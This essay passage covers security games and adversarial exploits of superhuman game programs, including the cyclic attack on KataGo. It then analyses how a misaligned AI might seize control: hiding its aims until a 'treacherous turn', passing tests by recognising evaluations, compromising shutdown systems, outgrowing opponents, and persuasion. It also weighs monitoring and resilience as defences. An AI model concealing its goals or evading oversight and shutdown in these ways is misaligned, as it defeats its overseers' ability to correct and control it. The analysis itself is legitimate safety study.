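*Rebel Capacity, Intelligence Gathering, and Combat Tactics* (Sonin and Wright, 2024) models this kind of spying as a Blotto game. A government can defend only some of its targets, so it chooses which ones at random. Rebels then receive a report on each target that is right with probability θ. With two targets, one guard and one attack, a rebel with no information finds the unguarded target half the time. If θ is 0.8, he finds it 80 per cent of the time. Better information should also make attacks more clustered,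 because rebels concentrate on the targets that look weak.

Sonin and Wright tested the model on declassified American records of the war in Afghanistan from 2006 to 2014. The Taliban taxed opium, so good growing conditions gave local commanders more money. When conditions improved, the rebels attacked more often and soldiers reported more new tactics. The increase in new tactics was almost entirely in districts where troops had detected rebels spying on them in 2006. Attacks also became more clustered in those districts, though this result was less certain when they compared each district with itself over time.

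The pattern fits the model, but other explanations are possible. The rebels may have spied most in the districts where they were already best organised, and the records include only the spying that troops noticed. The study also doesn't test whether either side used the right odds. It does suggest that random defence gives less protection when the enemy can watch the guards take up positions.

### Moves missing from the model

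The minimax guarantee covers only the options in the table. Suppose the attacker finds a river crossing that the defender has never considered. Even if the defender keeps choosing between the two roads with the optimal odds, the attacker can use the crossing and succeed 70 per cent of the time. The learning rule doesn't help either, because it only finds the best option on the defender's list, and guarding the river isn't on it.

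Once the defender adds the river to the list, he can guard one of three places. If guarding the crossing cuts the attacker's chance there to 0.2, the value of the new game is about 0.53:

| Stage | Attacker's average success |
|---|---|
| Two roads, both sides playing well | 0.43 |
| Attacker uses the river, defender unaware | 0.70 |
| Defender guards all three at the best odds | 0.53 |

The surprise has worn off, but the attacker is still better off than before the discovery, because each new route spreads the defender thinner. In this example, the attacker's overall lead grows even though the advantage from each route erodes. The defender could reverse that by finding a new way to block a road.

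Real planners often leave things out. In the first trials on the Los Angeles rail system, officers couldn't follow their schedules because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting them. No opponent caused these interruptions, but Perrault and colleagues still had to build a new model that allowed for them. Opponents can also act unexpectedly, as Afghan rebels did when they used weapons and formations that surprised the soldiers who recorded them.

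A much more intelligent side would probably gain most here, because it could invent moves its opponent had not imagined and also search for moves the opponent might invent and prepare for them. A clever defender may find an easy way to close several routes at once, so the advantage does not automatically go to the attacker. Neither side can prove that it has listed every possible move.

### Unknown payoffs, several equilibria and hard sums

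Even a planner with a complete list of options has to know how well each one works. If the defender believes that attacks over the unguarded bad road succeed 30 per cent of the time, he will guard the good road 8 times in 9 and expect 28 per cent of attacks to succeed. If the true figure for the unguarded bad road is 60 per cent, an attacker who knows this can take that road every time and succeed 54 per cent of the time.

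ARMOR's designers set its payoffs by interviewing airport security experts. The program can also assign probabilities to several types of attacker with different aims. Greater intelligence would help a planner learn more from tests, maps and past battles, but attacks on airports are rare, so any analyst has few to learn from. An enemy can also mislead the planner by holding back its best methods, as in Axelrod's model of surprise.

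A game may also have more than one equilibrium, where an equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other. This is not a problem in games of pure opposition. Dziubiński (2025), in *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game*, notes that all equilibria of such a game give the same result, and that each side can use its part of any of them without knowing which the other has chosen.

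In most real conflicts, however, the two sides share some interests, because both want to avoid the worst outcomes. Two convoys meeting at a one-lane bridge each want to cross first, but both would rather wait than collide. Either convoy going first is an equilibrium, and the mathematics does not determine which will happen. Even a more intelligent commander has to know what the other expects. Intelligence might help him make a convincing threat or promise, but that may do no good if the other commander isn't watching.

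Greater intelligence, or simply a faster computer, helps most directly with the amount of computation that planning requires. A full strategy for chess says what to do in every possible position, and Forgó points out that no computer could list all such strategies. The problem is worse in war. If each side chooses one of two roads every week, and losses carry over from week to week, there are about a million possible histories after 10 weeks and more than 10³¹ after a year. Programs for poker and Go manage with approximate solutions.

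Computers can already solve many useful games. Jain and colleagues could solve air marshal scheduling problems with thousands of targets in under 15 minutes. Computers can also solve Blotto games efficiently, although Dziubiński found that mathematicians still lacked explicit formulas for some small ones, such as 7 units against 5 on three battlefields.

A side that can compute better gains only what its opponent loses by approximating. A defender on the two roads who guards the good one 60 per cent of the time, instead of 67, concedes 0.48. Even an attacker with unlimited computing power could gain at most 0.05 from that mistake.

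## Do superhuman game-playing programs stay ahead once people adapt?

A program that plays chess or Go only approximates the best strategy, so it must have weaknesses, and an opponent who finds one can keep exploiting it until someone fixes the program. Games are the cleanest test of how much such weaknesses matter because the two sides usually start with equal forces, every move is recorded, and the same opponents can meet thousands of times.

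### Chess, with and without all the pieces

Chess programs of the 1990s calculated tactics better than people, but could look only a limited number of moves ahead. Grandmasters learned to keep the position closed and build slowly towards an advantage that lay beyond the program's search. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997, but this slow approach still worked against other programs for some years. In October 2002 Kasparov's successor, Vladimir Kramnik, used it to win two of his first three games against Deep Fritz, which ran on a computer anyone could buy. The match ended 4–4.

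Kramnik lost 4–2 to a newer version of Deep Fritz in 2006 without winning a game, and that was the last major match on equal terms. Faster computers could search deeper, and programmers had improved how programs judged quiet positions, so programs could now detect slow plans they had once missed. Grandmasters have not found another method that works against them.

Interest has since moved to games in which the program starts without one of its pieces, which show roughly how much material its skill is worth. The best-known programs for these games are versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, which the American grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs on computers at home. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, lost one match 14–2 when Leela started without a knight and another 9.5–4.5 when it started without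 a rook. Nakamura drew a match of even faster games in which Leela started without a queen.

People do much better when they have time to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares two sets of games that Leela began without a rook:

| Opponents | Time for each player | Leela's wins | Draws | Leela's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39 | 11 | 9 |
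| Club players to international masters | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 | 8 | 5 |

Leela scored about as well against the weaker players as against the elite, whose average rating was nearly 550 points higher. Kaufman estimates that slow games made Leela's performance about 600 rating points worse relative to people, a gap at which the higher-rated player would normally score about 97 per cent. He thinks that at the slow pace a strong grandmaster would break even if Leela started without a knight, and an international master would break even if it started without a rook. Winning still took great care, and all five people who beat Leela in Jerusalem had accuracy scores of at least 97 per cent when another engine checked their moves.

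Practice helps too. In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could finish ahead over 30 fast games in which Leela had no queen and its opponent had no queenside knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters tried and scored well below even. Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, had a losing record on the first day but finished ahead by 20 to 14. He said his many earlier one-minute games against the version without a queen had helped. In *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, another player describes beating Leela with an old opening line, which was possible because the version without a knight does not avoid standard openings.

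Leela's developers also adapt. They retrained its neural network for games it starts without a knight, and the new version beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman by 14 wins to 2, with 2 draws, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). Each side had 15 minutes, so time pressure alone doesn't explain his losses. Players who study Leela can win with a large enough head start, but they now need a larger one than before.

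### Poker players who compared notes

In January 2017, four professional poker players had a better chance to search for a program's weaknesses. They played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University. The game was two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players may bet any amount they have. In the evenings the professionals shared what they had learned and planned the next day's tests. They had reason for hope, since an earlier program from the same university had lost to professionals in 2015.

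Libratus had a precomputed strategy for only a limited set of bet sizes. If an opponent bet a different amount early in a hand, it responded as if the bet were the nearest size in that set, which could lead to mistakes. The professionals therefore tried unusual amounts. Every night, a supercomputer selected amounts that they had used often and that were far from any size already in the set, and calculated proper responses to them. The players' search for weaknesses thus helped determine which gaps in the program's strategy were filled first.

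Libratus finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips, or nearly $15 a hand in a game where the larger compulsory bet was $100. All four professionals lost to it. The overnight repairs were only part of the reason, because Libratus also recalculated its strategy during the later stages of each hand, and the final score doesn't show how much each contributed. The match is still good evidence that a program can stay ahead of experts who work together against it, at least for 20 days and when the program can change too.

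Libratus aimed for a strategy with low exploitability, meaning few weaknesses for any opponent to find, instead of trying to learn its opponents' habits. The same approach has since worked in Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identity of 40 pieces from the other. In 2022 DeepMind's program DeepNash won 84 per cent of 50 ranked games against expert players online. In 2025 a much cheaper program, Ataraxos, lost only one of 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history. Twenty games is very little time to find a weakness, though, so these results are better evidence of the programs' skill than of how they would do against opponents who had studied them for a year.

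### Four days against OpenAI Five

In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0 at Dota 2, a computer game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. A few days later, OpenAI let anyone play against the program online for four days, without updating it. It won 7,215 games and lost 42.

Only 29 of the roughly 3,200 teams beat OpenAI's program, and one team reportedly won ten games in a row. If every team had had the average chance of winning, about 0.6 per cent, such a run would essentially never have happened, so this team was either exceptionally good or had found something that worked every time. If the program had stayed online for months, other players might have copied the team's approach, but OpenAI could also have trained the program against it. The event ended before anyone could see which would happen faster. The game was also restricted to 17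 of its more than 100 characters, which left people fewer unusual combinations to try.

### The attack on KataGo

The most thorough search for a weakness came in Go, where two players place stones on a grid to surround territory and can capture stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023, first released in 2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program.

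KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary could run the network on any position but could not see the network's internal values. Because the adversary began by playing randomly, the researchers first matched it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to a stronger version whenever it was winning often enough.

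The adversary soon learned to make KataGo pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo would pass while it was still behind under the strict scoring rules used in computer Go. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games this way against KataGo's network playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

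They repeated the training against the repaired program, and the new adversary found a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it, a method that became known as the cyclic attack. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

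KataGo gets stronger as it examines more positions before each move. At 4,096 positions it is well above the best human players, but the cyclic adversary still won 97 per cent of games against it. At 10 million positions, which can take over an hour a move on a good home computer, the adversary's win rate fell only to 72 per cent, over 50 games.

The adversary had found a flaw in KataGo that ordinary opponents, including KataGo itself during training, hardly ever tested. It had not become a stronger player than KataGo, since amateurs beat it easily.

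People could use the flaw too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. The method also worked for a human player against several other leading programs.

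### Three defences that failed

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions in which the attack was already under way. Within months the original adversary was winning almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, which took about half as much computing as its original training. It then won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 positions per move, using a slightly different version of the same attack.

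Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, set out to see whether any straightforward defence would last. They tested three:

- Wu's method of practising from dangerous positions, which by then had been running for much longer.
- Nine rounds in which they trained an adversary to beat the program, then trained the program to beat that adversary.
- A new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from the kind KataGo uses.

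Each defended program then faced new adversaries trained specifically against it:

| Defended program | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, by the last round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
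| After nine rounds | Cyclic, by a separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, by the same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from taking one back. The other attacks were all variations on the ring that differed in size and shape. A person who understands why the ring is in danger can defend any version of it. The programs seem to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning what they have in common.

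The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds of training, the program lost 81 per cent of its games to the separate adversary when examining 512 positions a move, but only 4 per cent when examining 4,096. The last round's adversary still did well when the program examined many more positions, so extra search protected the program from only some attackers.

Training the separate adversary also took less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train its target. That figure makes the attack look more efficient than it was, because most of the target's training had gone into learning to play Go well, which the adversary never did.

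Over the nine rounds, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, and the program usually beat every earlier adversary once it examined at least 16 positions a move. It lost to the new adversaries because Tseng and colleagues stopped training it before they trained those adversaries. A program that kept learning during the contest might have countered each attack with a fraction of the computing used to find it. Tseng and colleagues suggest this kind of defence but did not test it.

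It is unclear whether KataGo is still this vulnerable, because nobody seems to have published a comparable attack on a network newer than the one from May 2024. Wu has kept adding dangerous positions to its training, and KataGo can now use transformers. The vision transformer result suggests that changing the type of network would not be enough on its own, although a much larger network might behave differently. Both teams also point to the methods behind Libratus and DeepNash, which search for strategies that are hard to exploit and might find such flaws during training.

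### What Go players learned from the programs

While researchers looked for weaknesses in Go programs, professional players learned from them. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4 games to 1. A 2023 study by Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a modern Go program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Move quality had barely changed for decades before AlphaGo, then rose quickly. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before in the same position.

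The timing is consistent with an effect of AI, since strong programs that anyone could study became available around 2017 and 2018. Professionals may partly have been memorising the openings the program played most often, which would raise their scores when a similar program rated their moves without necessarily improving the rest of their game. But Shin and colleagues found that new moves tended to be better even after players had left sequences they could have memorised from a program.

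Programs improved too. In 2019 Shin Jin-seo, then an 18-year-old South Korean Go professional, lost to a Korean program called HanDol and told reporters that his generation would struggle to win even if they worked hard (Aju News). He became the world's top-ranked player and studied extensively with AI. In July 2026 he won two of three games against KataGo, starting each game with two extra stones.

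羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts the value of the two stones at about 17 points. Shin also had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating while he thought. He lost the first game badly. In the second, he chose a long, complicated opening sequence that filled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He won that game by 4.5 points. 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026) reports that he won the third by 11.5.

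Shin changed his plan after one defeat and it worked, though three games are too few to show how much the change mattered. He doesn't appear to have used the cyclic attack. Lee Sedol, now retired, says in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go* that he has lost to AI even with a two-stone handicap. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) assumes that nobody can now compete with the top programs on even terms. People have improved over ten years of learning, but they still need a handicap unless they know a trick like the cyclic attack.

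### From games to war

A lost game does very little harm. Xiong could lose on his first day and come back the next, and the adversary that beat KataGo had to lose a great many games before it found anything useful. An army that lost its first hundred battles could not keep fighting. Games therefore make adaptation look more powerful than it would be in a conflict where early defeats do serious damage. They are a better guide to contests in which each loss is small, such as the one between roadside bombs and jammers.

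Most of these programs also stayed the same while people looked for their weaknesses, which again makes the people look better than they are. Libratus is the main exception, and it won comfortably. The attack on KataGo also needed an exact copy of the program, which the adversary could play against to see how it would respond to any position. A general can't do that with an enemy commander, but he might be able to do it with an enemy's planning software if he could steal a copy and the enemy kept using the same version.

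The effect of fixed rules is harder to assess, because they bias the comparison between games and war in both directions. They help the program a great deal by letting it practise. AlphaGo and its successors played millions of games against themselves under exactly the rules they would face later, whereas a military planner has only simulations that may be wrong about what matters most. In this respect, games exaggerate what a superior planner could do in a war.

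But fixed rules also limit how much a player can gain from intelligence. KataGo can't invent a new kind of stone, recruit a third player or cut off its opponent's electricity. There is also a best possible way to play, which no amount of intelligence can improve on. Before AlphaGo, Go players said that a top professional would need only about three extra stones against a perfect opponent. If that is roughly right, the largest possible lead over a top professional is small, and a far more intelligent program could add little to it. War has no comparable limit that anyone knows of, so games understate the advantage of greater intelligence. The freedom to invent probably matters more than a planner's lack of practice in a long war, but less in a short one against an unfamiliar enemy.

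The handicap games suggest that resources can make up for a large difference in skill. A knight and a few hours to think may be enough for a strong grandmaster to beat a program, and two stones and extra time were enough for Shin. But no one can translate a knight's advantage into military resources, so we can't use these results to work out how much cleverer a weaker army would have to be. The people who beat the programs had also spent their lives on one game, and few officials or soldiers have that much practice at the particular conflict they are in.

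Another program discovered the ring attack against KataGo, and people then learned it from that program. Players had used KataGo for about three years, as an opponent and to analyse their own games, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the flaw before. Opponents looking for a superior planner's weaknesses would probably need AI of their own, though a much less capable one might be enough. The program that found the ring attack used about a seventh of KataGo's training computation and could not beat an amateur.

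## Could a misaligned AI win before its opponents adapt?

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Some writers on AI think humanity would get far less practice against such an AI than the adversary got against KataGo. They accept that people adapt, but argue that the AI could take control of the world first, much as a side with an innovation in the lag model can win outright before its opponent develops a countermeasure. Whether an AI would try to take control is a separate dispute.

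The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case that a misaligned AI could win before its opponents adapt in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagined a system so far ahead of people at planning, hacking, persuasion and invention that it gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to secure lasting control over all opponents. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AIs no cleverer than people could also defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the case most confidently. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares humanity's position to that of a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army (reviewed in Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

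*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a decisive strategic advantage as a lead that its holder can maintain indefinitely or even increase. An AI could keep such a lead even if each of its weapons lost its effect within weeks, provided it replaced them in time. The argument therefore conflicts with the claim that a clever side's overall lead is capped, but not with the claim that each single advantage erodes.

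These writers describe five routes an AI could take to such a lead, separately or together: hiding until the end, acting too fast for people to respond, striking in several ways at once, outgrowing its opponents, and winning people over so that no opposition forms.

### Hiding until the end

Opponents can't start working on a countermeasure until they notice the threat. Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and strikes only when it is strong enough to win. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) sets out the reasoning: an AI whose aims conflict with ours has an incentive to conceal them until people can no longer interfere. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse add that by the time people discovered the deception, the AI might have copied itself widely and compromised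 the systems meant to shut it down.

To succeed this way, an AI would have to pass every test and keep its preparations secret. Rendall and colleagues note that leading systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour, so passing tests may be the easier part. Preparations leave traces, and if they had a 5 per cent chance of exposure each month, the probability of keeping them secret would be 0.54 for one year and 0.29 for two. Larger preparations would probably carry a higher monthly risk.

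Good monitoring could block this route. Kraus suggests using cheap, fast language models to read an AI's memories, outputs and messages continuously for signs of malice. Developers also replace their leading models every few months, so an AI that waits too long may lose its position to a successor with different goals. Rendall and colleagues point out that an AI that expected people to shut it down might have reason to strike first, and it might then do so before it was ready.

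A failed attempt would give people the information they lacked, but they might not act on it. Karnofsky expected some warning signs but doubted they would be enough, since civil wars and revolutions can break out very quickly despite warning signs. He also thought people would keep using AI after scattered incidents because it would be so useful.

### Acting too fast, or in several ways at once

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that machines could in principle think thousands of times faster than people, because the switches in a computer chip work much faster than neurons. At 1,000 times human speed, an AI would do nearly three years of human thinking in a day. France took about three weeks to change its defences in 1940, which was too slow even against an enemy who thought at human speed.

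This route works only if thinking can speed up the decisive steps. An AI cannot make cells grow or concrete set faster by thinking harder. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it could get more out of existing data, rely on simulations, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that these methods could save a lot of time but doubts that they would make radically new technology easy to invent, especially for an AI only moderately smarter than people.

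People could also prepare responses that don't wait for a human decision. Sienicki and Sienicki describe intervention as a sequence in which people detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and then act. They note that automatic limits can stop an activity before anyone understands it. But people have to set up the limits beforehand, and operators will be tempted to switch them off if they cause too many false alarms.

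An AI that attacked in several ways at once would give people several problems at the same time. According to AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, a superintelligent AI would probably combine many methods in this way. This resembles combination therapy, but it should work less well against people, because they can solve the problems one at a time. The comparison is closer if the attack also stops people from communicating or learning what happened.

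The plan's chance of success depends heavily on how many of its parts have to work. Suppose it has four parts, each with an independent 70 per cent chance of working. The plan succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time if any one part is enough to win, but 24 per cent if all four have to work. An AI would also find it hard to rehearse such a plan without giving it away.

Defenders can force an attacker to succeed at more things by keeping independent communications, spare supplies and manual ways to run essential services. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call this kind of societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. It does not require anyone to predict the attack, because people who survive its initial effects with working institutions can start to adapt. But resilience requires a lot of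 human and organisational change, which Kapoor and his co-authors think is slow.

### Outgrowing the opposition

Karnofsky's main argument does not depend on a sudden blow. He used an estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra to calculate that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That is roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, pay for more computers and run more copies. The estimate assumes that training an AI takes far more computing than running it. If training took less computing, or running took more, there would be fewer copies.

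A side with much greater resources can withstand losing its advantages one after another, as Britain did in the naval race with Germany. But growth takes time and is hard to hide. An AI that began with a thousandth of the world's resources would need about ten doublings to match everyone else. That would take five years if its resources doubled every six months, and ten months if they doubled every month. If the rest of the world grew just as fast, the AI would never catch up.

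This route requires people to keep supplying chips, electricity and customers. They could stop, but Sienicki and Sienicki explain why that may be difficult. A shutdown works well when people identify the danger in time, know which machines are involved, and can stop them without causing something worse. Once hospitals, banks and power companies depend on an AI, switching it off itself does serious harm. An organisation might keep the legal right to switch it off but have no acceptable way to operate afterwards. Fallback systems that staff have practised using would make the threat of a shutdown more credible.

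### Leaving no opposition

An AI would face the least risk from adaptation if nobody tried to stop it. A coalition might not form if enough people trusted the AI, profited from it or disagreed about the danger. *The Balance of Power in World History* found that rising empires benefited from similar divisions and bought off their opponents one at a time. Rendall and colleagues cite a suggestion that an AI could offer its help to foreign governments that had little to lose.

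AI is already good at persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Covert persuasion seems much weaker. In a November 2026 experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, a chatbot spent eight weeks secretly arguing against people's views on an economic policy and moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. An AI may therefore have to choose between persuading people effectively and hiding that it is doing so.

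Persuading someone to give to charity is also much easier than persuading a government to surrender power. Weisiger doubts that any message, however well written, could convince people to act against their core interests, and expects that suspicion of AI propaganda would harden resistance. But the AI wouldn't need to convince people to accept defeat if it could convince enough of them that there was no threat, or that acting against it could wait.

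### Weisiger's reply

In November 2025, Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, published a fuller reply to claims that AI would win easily. The essay is about states that use artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Such a system would make better and faster decisions, but Weisiger argues that war limits the value of both improvements.

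Better decisions help less than one might expect because opponents in war learn to be unpredictable. Even a perfect intelligence would lose to such opponents a significant part of the time. Some of the best plans are also gambles, so an AGI might identify the best one available and still fail. The German plan of 1940, for example, would have failed if the Allies had recognised it sooner and moved their forces to the Ardennes.

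A military AGI would probably have blind spots. Today's systems solve hard problems but fail unexpectedly at basic ones, and even superhuman Go programs have such flaws. Weisiger thinks motivated enemies would find and exploit these weaknesses, especially when the system was new.

According to the essay, an AGI is most likely to far outperform people in computer networks. Yet no cyberattack has disabled a whole society, although Russia has had strong reason to try in Ukraine, and an AGI has no reliable way to reach a computer that isn't connected to a network. On the ground, armies spread out, hide and give up territory to gain time. Weisiger concludes that "all the intelligence in the world cannot reason around a well-prepared defense". An AGI could find the way through with the fewest losses, but those losses would still be heavy.

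Speed might overcome some of these obstacles, for example if swarms of drones overwhelmed a local defence. Weisiger responds that in Ukraine each innovation has led to others that limit its effects. A system that gives one side a large advantage also becomes the enemy's most obvious target. An army that relied on AGI would therefore have to keep replacing its equipment, and could fight only as fast as its factories could resupply it.

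Nuclear weapons are the last military obstacle. They are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop, and one successful strike could do intolerable damage. Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders trying to disarm a nuclear power under those conditions. Even a complete conventional victory might not bring political control, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq.

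This is a strong case against an easy victory over a well-armed rival, but it is weaker when the two sides are very unequal in strength. Weisiger grants that AI would widen the gap between advanced armies and unprepared ones. Unpredictability also gives a much weaker side only limited help, as the Colonel Blotto games show.

### An AI without a country

Some of Weisiger's points apply equally to a misaligned AI acting alone. It would have blind spots and depend on supplies. Early on, it would need people to make chips, run power stations and carry out repairs, so destroying human society too soon would destroy its own means of survival. This constraint would weaken as robots took over the work.

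The point about gambles also applies here, but the AI might be more willing to take one. A government that gambles risks losing a country it already controls, while an AI that expected its developer to retrain or replace it next month might have little to lose by trying, even with poor odds.

Unpredictability would be less useful to people if the AI ran their computers and could read their plans. People could make some decisions off the network, though more slowly.

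Of the defences used against states, nuclear deterrence would work least well against a misaligned AI. A state has cities and leaders that an enemy can threaten, but a misaligned AI might be running in data centres inside the countries it was fighting, which could then bomb it only by bombing their own territory. The threat of a nuclear strike might still restrain an AI that needed their infrastructure. Air-gapping, which keeps a computer off all networks, would protect people against an AI as well as against a state, unless the AI persuaded someone with access to help it.

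How hard it is to govern a conquered people also depends on what the AI wants. The United States needed Afghans and Iraqis to cooperate with a new political order. An AI that needed human labour would have a similar problem, and people could bargain by refusing to work. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) examines how this bargaining power might shrink. In its most favourable case, people can punish the AI. In a worse case they can't, but rival AIs compete for what people produce. In the worst case, a powerful AI has no long-term stake in humanity's future, so people have neither protection.

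Sienicki and Sienicki add that an AI opposed by people would need strategic competence, which stories of takeover often assume without argument. It would have to anticipate people's responses, allocate resources, and revise its plans when they failed. Kapoor and his co-authors see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. Taking over the world is an extremely open-ended task, and no AI can train for it by trying it thousands of times. Still, better simulations and experience in business or war could teach an AI some of the same skills.

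The same article also warns against assuming that institutions will adapt in time. Aviation and medicine became much safer by learning from accidents, which shows that institutions can improve but not that they will improve fast enough. Sienicki and Sienicki treat the danger as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control. Suppose both could be measured on one scale, and that in a year AI capability rises from 50 to 80 while control rises from 45 to 60. Control would have improved by a third, but the gap would have grown from 5 to 20.

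### The conquest analogy

Arguments about AI takeover often cite the Spanish conquests in the Americas, in which a few hundred men brought down empires of millions. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that these conquests are precedents for an AI taking over with only a modest technological lead.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. He entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in November and took its ruler captive. The following summer, the Aztecs killed hundreds of Spaniards and drove the rest out. The Aztecs learned to dodge gunfire by moving from side to side, and planted stakes in the lake to stop Spanish boats. But smallpox killed a large part of the population that autumn, and Cortés came back with tens of thousands of local allies who hated Aztec rule. The city fell in August 1521.

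The Incas adapted more thoroughly, but later. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in November 1532, just after an Inca civil war. When the Incas rebelled under Manco Inca in 1536, they trapped Spanish columns in mountain passes, rolled boulders down on them, and used captured weapons and horses. But by then the Spaniards held the capital, had local allies, and were receiving reinforcements by sea. The last Inca stronghold fell in 1572.

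The Mapuche, in what is now southern Chile, also faced Spanish horses, steel and guns, and European diseases. One of their leaders, Lautaro, had served the Spanish governor Pedro de Valdivia and knew how his cavalry fought. In December 1553 Lautaro sent fresh groups of warriors against the Spaniards one after another until the horses were exhausted, and Valdivia was among the dead. The Mapuche soon had many horses of their own. After a rising that began in 1598, Spain lost its towns south of the Biobío River, and in 1641 it agreed to treat the river as a frontier. Chile occupied the region between 1861 and 1883, more than three centuries after the fighting began.

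The Mapuche had no emperor to capture and no capital whose fall would end the war, so they survived long enough to learn. They could also copy one of Spain's most important advantages, its horses, by breeding their own. Their land was less attractive to Spain than Mexico or Peru, which may have helped, though Spain still valued it enough to keep a paid army there from the early seventeenth century.

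The comparison suggests that opponents of a misaligned AI would do better if they had many centres of decision and tools they could copy. It also shows that a long resistance can still fail. The Mapuche eventually lost to an industrial state with railways, telegraphs and modern rifles, a much stronger opponent than Valdivia.

An AI would lack some of the conquistadors' advantages. Spain's ships and workshops were across an ocean, beyond the reach of any Aztec or Inca army, while an AI's computers would at first be in its opponents' territory. Developers can also decide which tools to give an AI, whereas Atahualpa, who sent an envoy to inspect Pizarro's men and their weapons, had no say in what they carried. But an AI could copy itself and think faster than its opponents, which Pizarro could not do. The famous conquests are also a biased sample, because people more easily remember the small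 expeditions that won empires than the many that failed.

### How long a lead lasts

Bostrom thought that whether one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage depended largely on how its lead over its rivals compared with the time AI took to become superintelligent. If the transition took days, a project a few months ahead could complete it before anyone else had started, but if it took decades, several projects would probably reach each stage close together.

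The leading developers were close in late 2026. In November, Epoch AI's benchmark index put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly level. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and the best downloadable American model was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI had put the gap in cyber skills between downloadable and closed models at six to seven months.

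These figures understate the leaders' advantage, because the leading companies have stronger unreleased models. Followers may catch up quickly partly because they can train on the outputs of the leaders' public models. If a company kept its best model secret, its rivals might catch up more slowly.

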